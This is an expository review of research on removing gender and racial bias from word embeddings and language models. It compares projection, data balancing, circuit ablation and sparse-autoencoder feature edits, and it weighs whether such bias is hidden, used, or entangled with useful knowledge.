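$$\mathbf{w}' = \frac{\mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{w} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{g} \rVert}$$

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender. A further step adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word such as "babysit" was equally close to both.

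By the measures of the time, the edit worked very well. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. For the female counterpart of "doctor", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the edited one returned "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that **g** did not capture everything. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". They called this indirect bias. It seemed to shrink after the edit, but they had no ground truth for measuring how much remained.

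### Recovering the old bias

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured the bias that remained. They tested this edited embedding and GN-GloVe, whose training pushes gender into one coordinate that users can then drop. They labeled each word by its bias in the original embedding and checked whether the labels could still be recovered from the edited vectors.

| Test | Projection: before → after | GN-GloVe: before → after |
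|---|---|---|
| Sort the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters. How often does the cluster match the old label? | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Train a classifier on 1,000 biased words. How often does it label 4,000 others correctly? | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlate each profession's old bias with its number of male-biased neighbours. | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Male names also remained closer than female names to words about careers, mathematics and science, although the association with science was only just statistically significant in the projected embedding.

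So much survived because the projection barely changes how similar occupations are to each other. If two occupations each have the average cosine of 0.08 with **g**, removing that component lowers their similarity by only about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that **g** can measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. They warned that even after the edit, a résumé classifier trained on past hiring data could learn to favour men through such neighbouring words.

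The clustering and classification results probably overstate the remaining stereotypes. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which the lists of gendered words had missed, and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful embedding would separate these two groups because they concern different subjects. The result for professions is harder to explain this way, but the projection did weaken that pattern somewhat.

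Later erasure methods, such as INLP and LEACE, are designed to prevent any linear classifier from recovering a concept, which is a much stricter goal than removing one direction.

### Better scores with gender still inside

A model's output can become less biased while its internal representations stay the same. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, shows this with RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. The researchers trained it to identify people's professions from biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. They changed the training data instead of editing a located mechanism, so the study is only indirect evidence about edits, but their check of the internal representations would work for either method.

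One version of the data had biographies removed until each profession had as many men as women (subsampling). Another had biographies repeated to reach the same balance (oversampling), and a third had first names and words like "she" and "husband" deleted (scrubbing). For each profession, the researchers computed how much more often the model correctly classified women than men, then correlated these gaps with the share of women in the profession. A high correlation means the model classifies women more accurately, relative to men, in professions with a larger share of women.

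To test how much gender information remained in the model, they trained a probe for gender on growing portions of the data and scored how well it predicted the rest. The score, called compression, is high when gender is easy to extract. They then retrained only the last layer, using the original, unbalanced biographies.

| Training data | Compression (gender) | Bias correlation | After retraining the last layer |
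|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling looked like the best remedy, but most of the bias came back after retraining. Gender had been nearly as easy to extract as in the original model, as measured by the compression score, which was a sign that the bias might return. In a further experiment, the researchers trained only a final layer on the subsampled data and left RoBERTa itself unchanged, yet the correlation fell to 0.15.

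The other results are mixed. Scrubbing left the least gender information and its score held steady, but it had barely improved the model on this measure to begin with. The subsampled model kept much of its gain on a different measure, which compares the actual professions of men and women who received the same prediction. It scored 1.32 after retraining, compared with 9.70 for the original model. On the pronoun task, adding copies of the training examples with the genders swapped cut the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3, and retraining raised it only to 3.7. So only some of the debiasing was superficial. Gonen and Goldberg say that debiasing methods should not be trusted, but Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov explicitly decline to say this of methods used with care.

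### Models that pass the explicit tests

After their initial training on text, commercial chatbots go through alignment, which teaches them to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, argue that alignment hides bias in much the same way. They began with GPT-4, which correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions and showed little bias on two other benchmarks.

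They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair groups with qualities. The language-model version lists words and asks the model to write one of two group labels after each. Of the words that get the first group's label, let *p* be the share that the stereotype links to that group, and let *q* be the same share for the second group. The score is

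$$\text{bias} = p + q - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. In one reply about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" to seven words, five of them from the humanities, and "boy" to seven words, five of them from the sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another reply it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", for the maximum of 1. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, tested in early 2024, the researchers found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

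Bai and colleagues tested the models' decisions as well as their word associations. A model would write short profiles of two people and then assign each to one of two tasks or jobs. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary's job and the White candidate for the executive's. It was less biased when the researchers instead asked a yes-or-no question about one person. Karvonen and Marks also asked about one candidate at a time in their résumé experiments, so an edit that makes the "Yes" rates for Williams and Baker equal may not stop the model from preferring one of them in a direct comparison.

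The evidence that associations drive decisions is weaker. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times higher for each one-unit rise in the association score, but GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its word list may have influenced the decision that followed. Bai and colleagues acknowledge designing the decisions to mirror the word tests, which may make them less like real ones.

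### When a model represents race less

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that stereotyped associations were stronger in an aligned model than in its base version. Alignment that only covered up the associations would be expected to leave them about as strong as before. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, using prompts about the words "black" and "white" with words for weapons, guilt and unpleasantness. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotyped association, and implicit prompts asked it to make the pairing itself. The aligned model gave biased answers to 8.1% of the explicit prompts, against 49.6% for the base model. On the implicit prompts, where 50% would be neutral, the aligned model paired "black" with the negative words 91.4% of the time, against 64.1% for the base model.

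Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colours. To check, they turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B and gave it a prompt asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour. They replaced the masked word's activations with those of "black" or "white" from the implicit prompts and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

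A positive score means that the activations look more like colour than race. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt stated that the words were colours, and the base model scored −0.022. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model scored −0.345, so it could still represent race when the context made race clear. The researchers hypothesize that a representation of race triggers the restraint that the model learned in alignment, and that without this representation the old association is not suppressed.

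They tested this by adding race back. First they took the activations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model processed the implicit prompts. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Insertions in early layers (5 to 14) worked best, and those after layer 18 had almost no effect. Then they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial terms. Training only layers 1 to 20 reduced biased pairings to 42.3%, while training only the later layers reduced them to 58.7%. The early-layer version also gave fewer biased answers on BBQ (26.4%, down from 46.5%), but the share of questions it failed to answer clearly rose from 0.7% to 3.7%.

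Editing a model to weaken its representation of race could make the bias worse if the model uses that representation partly to detect and suppress discriminatory associations. Bai and colleagues make the related point that a model with no associations at all might be "race-blind" and unable to detect stereotypes.

There are good reasons not to apply this directly to hiring. Pairing the colour black with "tragic" may follow an old convention about colours, but Sun and colleagues count it as biased because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. When they used racial names instead, the aligned 70B model made the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, below the neutral level. The insertions may also have worked by displacing the colour meaning, with no learned restraint involved. The 8B model was a poor stand-in for a model that passes explicit tests, since it gave biased answers to 61.1%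 of the explicit prompts.

Karvonen and Marks also found the opposite, that neutralizing the race direction shrank their gaps. The two findings are compatible. In the résumés, the racial signal from a name apparently influenced the decision, so removing that signal removed the difference. In the word-pairing task, the negative associations of "black" as a colour could affect the answer without any representation of race. Whether blinding a model to race helps therefore seems to depend on whether the bias passes through the representation that the edit weakens.

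### Recoverable information and used information

The main reply to the hidden-bias view is that a successful probe shows only that information is recoverable. Showing bias requires evidence that the model uses the information in a decision where it should not matter.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used grammar to show that a model may not use the information a probe can recover from it. The study removed grammatical properties from BERT with INLP and measured whether BERT became worse at predicting words. A probe could identify parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and removing them cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%, so much of the damage came from losing this particular information. A probe could also find the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information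 barely changed word prediction, which rose to 94.2%. Across six properties, there was no significant relationship between how easily a probe could recover a property and how much BERT depended on it.

In this kind of test, a null result at one layer does not rule out that the model uses the information at another. Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The removal also has to be precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random projections did more damage than INLP in two of three cases, a problem that did not occur with mean projection or LEACE.

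Research on bias supports the same conclusion as the research on grammar, though not uniformly. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a standard score for bias in word embeddings with the bias of systems built on them, and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. A reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), used the same words for both scores so that they measured the same bias. It found moderate to high correlations for systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, but not for systems that detect hate speech.

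The compression score is similarly sensitive. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) report in *Choose Your Lenses* that it explained 57% of the variation in one measure of bias on the biographies when they probed the models for gender on the same biographies, but 2.5% when they probed the same models on WinoBias sentences. A probe may therefore need to use the kind of text on which the model makes its decisions.

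Models do use some of the information a probe can find. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of language model, also changed the bias in its outputs.

The most recent test favours the reply. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, Chilean surnames that signal social class. When forced to guess a person's university and school, seven of the eight assigned significantly more probability to high-status answers for elite surnames than for common ones, with a gap of as much as 62 percentage points for Gemini. The models then scored applications for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was statistically indistinguishable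 from zero within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, set in advance. Results for two others were imprecise, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite names by 0.095 standard deviations. Across the eight models, the strength of the association between surname and status had little relation to the surname's effect on decisions (a correlation of 0.20, with wide uncertainty).

These conditions made it easy to be fair, because the models scored one applicant at a time, with the relevant evidence laid out and, in the main test, explicit weights for each part. A version without the weights also produced no reliable advantage for elite names. But the gaps in the résumé experiments depended heavily on the prompt, so finding no effect here does not show that the associations have no effect elsewhere.

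### What each side has to show

A successful probe is a reason to look further into whether an edit only hid a bias. The sceptic needs to find a realistic condition in which the edited model treats Williams and Baker differently again, such as a direct comparison of the two candidates or retraining on the kind of hiring records an employer would use. The condition should not create the bias by itself, so the same retraining has to produce less bias in a comparison model that never had the information. The leftover information also has to cause the difference. One could test this by finding the direction that the probe relies on in the edited model, setting Baker's activations along it to Williams's value, and checking whether the answer changes.

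Someone who claims removal must show that the gap stays closed in the sceptic's conditions and that changing the leftover information doesn't change the decision. The edit doesn't have to make that information undetectable to every probe, and one that did might also stop the model from using Williams's pronouns correctly. Failing to find a significant gap is not enough, because a small experiment can easily miss one. It is better to follow Abdullah X's approach of deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter and collecting enough data to rule it out. Given Sun and colleagues' results, the tests should also include ambiguous prompts, in which a model may need to recognize race to avoid a stereotype.

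## The view that bias shares its machinery with useful knowledge

Even an edit that removes a bias may also remove something useful. If the neurons and connections that make a model follow "nurse" with "she" also make it follow "sister" with "she", switching them off to fix the bias will also damage the model's correct use of "she" for "sister". Researchers call this entanglement, and those who stress it expect most edits to reduce the model's knowledge or fluency along with its bias.

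How serious the problem is depends on what the two answers share. If they use the same neurons in different combinations, a finer tool could still separate them. SHIFT and ROBIN suggest that this is possible, since removing features, or part of a head's output, did less damage for the same benefit than removing whole neurons or heads. But if the model uses one calculation for both answers from start to finish, no edit could change one alone. Two studies from 2026 report that bias and useful knowledge are entangled. Another from the same year reports that race and gender bias are largely separable from knowledge of race and gender, although its results are more mixed.

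### One circuit for the nurse and the sister

Veloso and Schütze designed GKnow so that a factual prompt and a stereotyped one can differ in a single cue. The cue may be a pronoun, a name, an explicit word such as "woman", a noun such as "sister", or a stereotyped word such as "nurse" or "nurturing". The model then supplies, for example, a pronoun or the word "female". GKnow treats names as factual cues, though Veloso and Schütze concede that this can be inaccurate. In the hiring example, "she" for Tamika would count as factual even without the stated pronouns.

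They built a circuit for each kind of prompt in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They added 10,000 edges at a time, less than 1% of the total, until the circuit recovered 80% of the behaviour. They then tested whether the circuit for one task could also perform another, a measure known as cross-task faithfulness.

To calculate it, researchers take the circuit found for "sister" prompts and run the model on "nurse" prompts. On every edge outside the circuit, they replace the normal activation with one from an altered prompt, so that only the "sister" circuit carries information from the original prompt. The score is the share of the whole model's performance on "nurse" prompts that remains. A score of 1 means that the "sister" circuit performs as well as the whole model. The table gives the scores for Llama.

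| Answer required | Where the circuit came from | Score on factual nouns ("sister") | Score on stereotyped words ("nurse") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | Factual nouns | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Pronoun | Stereotyped words | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gender word | Factual nouns | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gender word | Stereotyped words | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The stereotype circuits handle the factual prompts about as well as the factual circuits do. The reverse substitution works less well. The "sister" circuit recovers 75% of the pronoun behaviour on "nurse" prompts, while the circuit found on those prompts recovers 89%. One explanation is that the model needs an extra step to get from "nurse" to "female", and then uses the same route to "she" as it does for "sister". If so, the extra step would be the place to edit, though Veloso and Schütze did not test this.

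Circuits do not usually substitute for each other this well. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half of the tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and half tested abilities such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits had little in common, even when both tasks were about form, but they did better on other tasks of their own kind than on tasks of the other kind.

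A large circuit can also score well on a small circuit's task just by containing the small circuit. In Llama, the stereotype circuit for gender words scored 0.77 on pronoun prompts with explicit cues such as "woman", even though the two circuits shared only 7% of their combined edges. A big difference in size could explain both the high score and the low overlap. So the scores are good evidence that stereotyped and factual gender share a route through the model, but they probably overstate how similar the two circuits are.

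### Switching off fifty neurons

To see what an edit would do, Veloso and Schütze ranked the neurons in Llama's MLPs by their contribution to gender answers on stereotyped prompts. They raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in *m* = 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability *P* of the expected answer responded:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

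Here *w* is the neuron's activation and w̄ is its normal value. They then set the 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero, as someone trying to remove the stereotype would. The next table shows how the model divided its probability among three answers: the expected one ("she" for both the nurse and the sister), the opposite gender, and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

| Prompts | Expected answer | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
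|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 67.7% → 47.0% | 28.9% → 23.8% | 3.4% → 29.2% |
| Factual | 91.5% → 79.9% | 7.2% → 12.4% | 1.3% → 7.8% |

The expected answer lost 20.6 percentage points on the stereotyped prompts and 11.6 on the factual ones. This gap overstates the edit's selectivity, because the factual answers started with a much larger lead, and the same push moves a probability less when it is close to 100%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a probability to its complement, correct for this. The expected answer's log-odds fell by an average of about 0.86 on the stereotyped prompts and 1.00 on the factual ones, so on this scale the edit did not affect the stereotyped answers more.

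Unexpectedly, nearly all the probability that the stereotyped answers lost went to neutral words, and "he" for the nurse became less likely too. If we count only the two gendered answers, the stereotyped one had 70% of the probability before the edit and 66% after it. The edit mostly made Llama less likely to give the nurse a gender at all. That may be a good result, since "they" is a reasonable pronoun for a nurse whose gender nobody has stated. However, Llama had preferred the right answer on every factual prompt before the edit, and afterward it preferred a different answer on about a tenth of them. In roughly half of those cases, that answer had the wrong gender.

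A researcher who had only a stereotype benchmark would miss this loss. Llama preferred the expected answer on 52.5% of GKnow's stereotyped prompts, down from 78.8%. On 104 gender items from StereoSet, it preferred the stereotype 60.6% of the time, down from 65.4%, and chose the nonsense word only slightly more often. Both results look like progress, but neither test checks words like "sister", which are female by definition, and the changes in the underlying StereoSet probabilities were not statistically significant.

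DiFair, a set of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, includes some that give no clue to gender and others that state or imply one. In the first group, the edit shrank the average gap between Llama's probabilities for masculine and feminine words from 6.5 points to 2.2, which is desirable. But it also shrank the gap in the second group, where the text justifies favoring one gender, from 45.6 points to 15.3. Both gaps fell by about two-thirds, so on this test the edit weakened the model's use of real gender information in the same proportion as its bias.

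In one control experiment, zeroing 50 random neurons changed nothing, so the damage depends on which neurons are switched off. In a second, Veloso and Schütze zeroed neurons that appeared only in the ranking for stereotyped prompts, which moved the average probabilities by only 0.3 points. The neurons that matter for the stereotype therefore seem to matter for factual gender as well. For example, one neuron near the end of Olmo promotes words such as "spokesman" and "handsome" and suppresses "she", "her" and "woman", and it ranks highly for both kinds of pronoun prompt. The second control is somewhat unfair, because strong neurons tend to show up in several rankings and the ones left over are likely to be weak.

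Some of the damage could come from setting the neurons to zero, as Hanna and colleagues warn. Veloso and Schütze repeated the experiment using each neuron's average value instead. In Llama, this cut the damage by at least half but left most of the stereotype in place. Scores fell from 67.7% to 61.5% on stereotyped prompts and from 91.5% to 88.2% on factual ones. In Olmo, zeroing had lowered scores by about 7 points on both kinds of prompt, but averaging lowered them by 13.9 points on stereotyped prompts and 32.5 on factual ones. So using zero does not fully explain the loss of factual knowledge, and the size of that loss depends heavily on the model and the method.

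### "We" and "they"

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, studied a broader bias, the tendency to write more warmly about "us" than about "them". One prompt reads "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and the matching one replaces "We" with "They". They combined 165 identities with four sentence patterns and gave the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

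Their main score adds up the probability of happy words among the likeliest next words, subtracts the probability of unhappy ones, and averages over the prompts:

$$L_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[P_{\text{happy}} - P_{\text{unhappy}}\right]$$

The score is computed separately for "we" and "they" prompts. It measures how positive the next word is, which is not quite the same as a preference for one group, and it is slightly higher for "they" than for "we" in all four models. But when the models wrote longer passages of 30 tokens, the "we" versions were more positive in every model, as expected.

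Using edge attribution patching, Prama and colleagues found that the influential edges are few and lie mostly in the middle and late layers. They report that removing the top 1% to 5% of edges lowers the total attribution score by about 90% in most cases, though removing the top 1% in Llama-2 lowers it by roughly 70%. This drop doesn't show that a small edit would remove nearly all the bias. An attribution score is only a gradient-based estimate of how much each edge matters, and when a few edges have very high scores, removing them always removes most of the total. When Prama and colleagues replaced the activations on the top 1% of edges, the measured bias in the output fell by 3% in GPT-2 Small and 36% in Llama-3, with the other two models in between. Replacing the activations on ten times as many edges reduced it no further in either Llama model.

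Another of their experiments allows a similar check. They kept only the 30 highest-scoring edges, ablated all the others, and recorded the difference Δ between the full model's score and the circuit's. They treat a small Δ as a sign that the circuit captures the bias, but Δ needs to be compared with the score it started from. If the circuit's score is the lower of the two, the share of the bias that it reproduces is

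$$\text{share} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{L_1(\text{full model})}$$

Although Llama-2 has the lowest Δ of the four models for "we" prompts, at 0.142, its circuit accounts for 19% of the full score of 0.175.

| Model | Share reproduced, "we" prompts | Share reproduced, "they" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14% | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 19% | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 36% | 29% |

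These shares are large for 30 edges, given that Llama-3 has more than 540,000, so the bias is concentrated to some degree. But they are far below the 80% that Veloso and Schütze required of a circuit, and most of the bias lies in the rest of the model.

The located edges also changed after further training. Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges before and after fine-tuning on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts. For "we" prompts, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its edges, Llama-3 kept about half and Llama-2 kept 2%. After fine-tuning meant to reduce the bias, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "we" prompts, but it kept 84% of the edges in a ranking based on both kinds of prompt. A mechanism seems unlikely to both vanish and stay largely in place, so the rankings themselves may be unstable. Comparing rankings from two halves of the same prompts would help settle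 this. Either way, a company that fine-tuned a model for hiring could not assume that an earlier map of its biased edges was still accurate.

The evidence for entanglement comes from three language tests that Prama and colleagues ran on the edited models. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, and WikiText-2 measures its perplexity on encyclopedia articles. As a control, they patched an equal number of randomly chosen active edges. The table shows the changes at the 1% level.

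| Model | Edges patched | Bias score | CoLA | HellaSwag | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Top-ranked | −3.2% | −9% | −7% | +440 |
| GPT-2 Small | Random | −1.6% | −13% | −5% | +1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | Top-ranked | −14.8% | −12% | −24% | +2,020 |
| GPT-2 Large | Random | −5.7% | −16% | −29% | +1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | Top-ranked | −26.4% | −18% | −64% | +6,256 |
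| Llama-2 7B | Random | −6.3% | −16% | −66% | +8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | Top-ranked | −35.6% | −21% | −54% | +101,349 |
| Llama-3 8B | Random | −9.9% | −19% | −50% | +303,301 |

The top-ranked edges affect the bias two to four times as much as random edges do, which supports the claim that they are important to it. The language tests are much weaker evidence that these edges are also important to language in general, since patching random edges does about as much damage on CoLA and HellaSwag and more on WikiText-2. Prama and colleagues themselves proposed looking for damage beyond what random edges cause, and there is hardly any. The experiment mainly shows that this kind of patching badly damages a model wherever one applies it.

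The damage is so severe that the bias scores mean little. A model that chose uniformly among all 128,256 tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 128,256, and the edited Llama-3 is not far from that. Such a model puts less probability on happy and unhappy words alike, so its score falls whether or not it has become fairer. Prama and colleagues acknowledge that this disruption may explain part of the reduction, and they do not propose the patching as a remedy. Some of their perplexity figures for larger edits are also probably wrong. At the 5% level, the increases for three models are 24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63, which differ by exact thousands, and independent measurements would almost never do this.

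### Separating stereotypes from recognition

Zhengyang Shan and Aaron Mueller give the main reply to the entanglement view in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They edited sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and checked whether the model could still recognize the race and gender associated with names.

Each prompt lists eight words and tells the model to write a label after each one. In the recognition task the words are first names, and the labels are "Black", "White", "Asian" and "Hispanic", or "Male" and "Female". In the stereotype task the words are professions such as "nurse" and "engineer", with the same labels. Names do carry information about race and gender, so the model ought to do well on the first task. On the second task, Shan and Mueller want it to spread its labels evenly. They measure the distance between the model's distribution of labels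 *P* and the even distribution *R*:

$$KL(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log_2\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

For race, the score is 0 if a profession gets all four labels equally often and 2 if it always gets the same one. For gender, the maximum is 1. If the model labels "sheriff" as White six times and Hispanic twice, the score is 0.75 × log₂ 3 + 0.25 × log₂ 1, or about 1.19.

They chose features in two ways. Attribution picks the features that most affect the probability of the model's answer, and correlation picks those most active when a given race or gender is present. For each method, they set the top 100 features per layer to zero on the last token of each name or profession. They also tried zeroing the features that both methods had picked. The table gives the results for race.

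| Features set to zero | Found on | Race bias (maximum 2) | Names recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.910 | 94.9% |
| Attribution | Names | 0.599 | 92.9% |
| Attribution | Professions | 0.700 | 94.3% |
| Correlation | Names | 1.125 | 95.2% |
| Correlation | Professions | 1.011 | 81.1% |
| Picked by both methods | Names | 1.784 | 95.1% |

Editing the attribution features found on names cut race bias by 34.2% and name recognition by only 2.1%. The corresponding edit for gender cut the bias by 6.1%, from 0.686 to 0.644, and recognition improved slightly, from 87.3% to 88.0%. Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms for stereotypes are separate from those for recognition. The race result supports this fairly well. The gender result is less informative because the edit left 94% of the bias in place, and removing the rest might still reduce recognition.

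A more natural test gives stronger evidence that gender bias can be separated from useful knowledge. Winogender is a set of 720 sentences that test whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the "gotcha" cases, the pronoun goes against the usual gender of the occupation. Zeroing the attribution features for gender and profession raised accuracy on these cases from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480, calculated from the overall scores, stayed at about 82% or 83%. The edit therefore removed most of the gotcha cases' disadvantage without harming the rest, as we would expect if the bias were cleanly separable from the knowledge.

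However, all four sets of features that Shan and Mueller tried raised accuracy on the gotcha cases to between 78% and 80%, including sets that had left gender bias on the profession task unchanged or slightly increased it. Either the profession task misses something that matters in ordinary sentences, or the improvement doesn't depend much on which of these features one removes.

Shan and Mueller found that the most influential features activate on numbers and dates, programming syntax and scientific terms, which have no obvious connection to race or gender. They suggest that the model treats formal and technical language as a sign of competence, which it then associates with particular groups. That is possible, but a list of eight professions contains no formal prose for such features to detect. The features may instead help the model produce lists in a fixed format, so that removing them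 makes its answers less rigid in general. In SHIFT, a person checked every feature before removing it, and would probably have kept these. It would be useful to know whether the edited Gemma can still do arithmetic and write code.

### Where the separation failed

Zeroing the features that both methods had picked gave the worst result for race, though one might have expected those features to be the most precise. Race bias rose by 96%, close to the point at which each profession always gets the same race, and name recognition did not decline. This fits the claim that stereotypes and recognition are separate, but it also means that checking recognition won't reveal when an edit makes the bias worse.

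Averages over professions hid similar failures. The most successful edit for race reduced bias by 1.45 for "sheriff" and 1.27 for "engineer", but increased it by 0.36 for "janitor", 0.31 for "sewer" and 0.26 for "carpenter". These figures are rough because each profession appeared only eight times, so a single changed label can noticeably move its score. Still, an employer who used the edited model to screen applicants for janitor jobs could get more biased results than with the original model.

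The edit failed most clearly on education, where the model had to say whether a profession calls for a high school, associate, bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree. An even spread of answers would make no sense, so Shan and Mueller compared the answers with US labour statistics. Zeroing the attribution features for education moved the answers further from the statistics, raising the score by 75.5%. Without the features that distinguish one profession from another, the model defaulted to its most common answer, which they call "prior collapse". It had answered bachelor's for teachers 75% of the time and master's 25% of the time, but after the edit it always answered bachelor's. For counselors, its answers went from mostly master's to 86% bachelor's and 14% high school.

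Prior collapse is a concrete example of entanglement. Beliefs about what a job requires mix facts with stereotypes about who does it, and the features that Shan and Mueller removed evidently carried the facts. Correlation worked much better here, cutting the score by 30.7%, although for race it had made the bias worse. But it also made some correct answers less consistent. The model had always given lawyers a doctoral degree, which is what the usual American law degree is, and after the edit it gave them a bachelor's 29% of the time. An edit can apparently improve the average match with the statistics while making the model less accurate about a particular job.

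Fluency also fell. The outputs' perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is to a language model (here GPT-2 Large), rose by about 30% on average after attribution edits. It rose by 70.5% after the edit based on gender and profession, but by only 3.4% after the best race edit. These numbers are hard to interpret because the outputs are lists of labels, so a stray full stop or line break can raise perplexity without affecting the answers. The share of labels that came from the permitted set is a more direct measure, and it averaged only 73.6% for edits based on race and profession. Shan and Mueller discard invalid labels, so the bias scores for these edits describe only the remaining answers.

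The results also depended on the label's position. When the model had to write the race before the word instead of after it, every edit substantially lowered name recognition and raised race bias. Gender bias still fell, but recognition now fell somewhat too. If stereotypes and recognition were separate throughout the model, reversing the order of two words should not matter this much. It seems more likely that they have some separate routes and some shared ones, and that the prompt helps determine which routes the model uses.

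### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the unit that researchers edit. Veloso and Schütze switched off whole neurons, and Prama and colleagues patched whole edges. Both units usually carry several kinds of information, which features are meant to separate. SHIFT succeeded with features where it had failed with neurons, but how well features separate information depends on the autoencoder. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) zeroed features one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They selected features that responded differently to a stereotyped answer and its alternative, for example "grandfather" and "grandson" as the person who can't use a phone. Zeroing such a feature could lower or raise the measured bias.

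For Llama, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used two sets of autoencoders, one with about 50 features active at a time and one with nearly 11,000. Patterns they found with one set did not reappear with the other. The two sets also differ in their training data, so it is unclear which difference matters. But both sets describe the same model, so a finding that bias and knowledge occupy separate features depends partly on the autoencoder used.

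The studies also used different models. Veloso and Schütze studied Llama and Olmo, and their results differ between the two. Shan and Mueller studied Gemma and could not repeat their edits on Llama, because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores too low to use. So nobody has run the neuron edit and the feature edit on the same model with the same prompts. That experiment would do more to settle the dispute than another study with a new model and a new test. It may already be feasible, since Tumurchuluun and colleagues got measurable effects from features in Llama-3.1-8B.

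A model can also score well on each measure of bias by failing in a different way. A model that labelled professions at random would score almost perfectly on Shan and Mueller's measure. One that produced gibberish would do well on Prama and colleagues' score, which depends on the probability of happy and unhappy words. On GKnow's stereotyped prompts, a model that could no longer distinguish "he" from "she" would look unbiased. A good score on any of these tests means little unless the researchers also test an ability the model should have kept.

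The choice of that control task is probably the main reason for the disagreement. GKnow's factual prompts use the same sentence and answer as the stereotyped ones and change only the cue, so comparing them is likely to reveal any machinery the model shares between the two. Recognizing the race of a name is a more distant control, because the model may take a different route from "Tamika" to "Black" than from "janitor" to a racial stereotype. An edit could pass Shan and Mueller's check on names and still damage how the model handles words like "sister", which they did not test.

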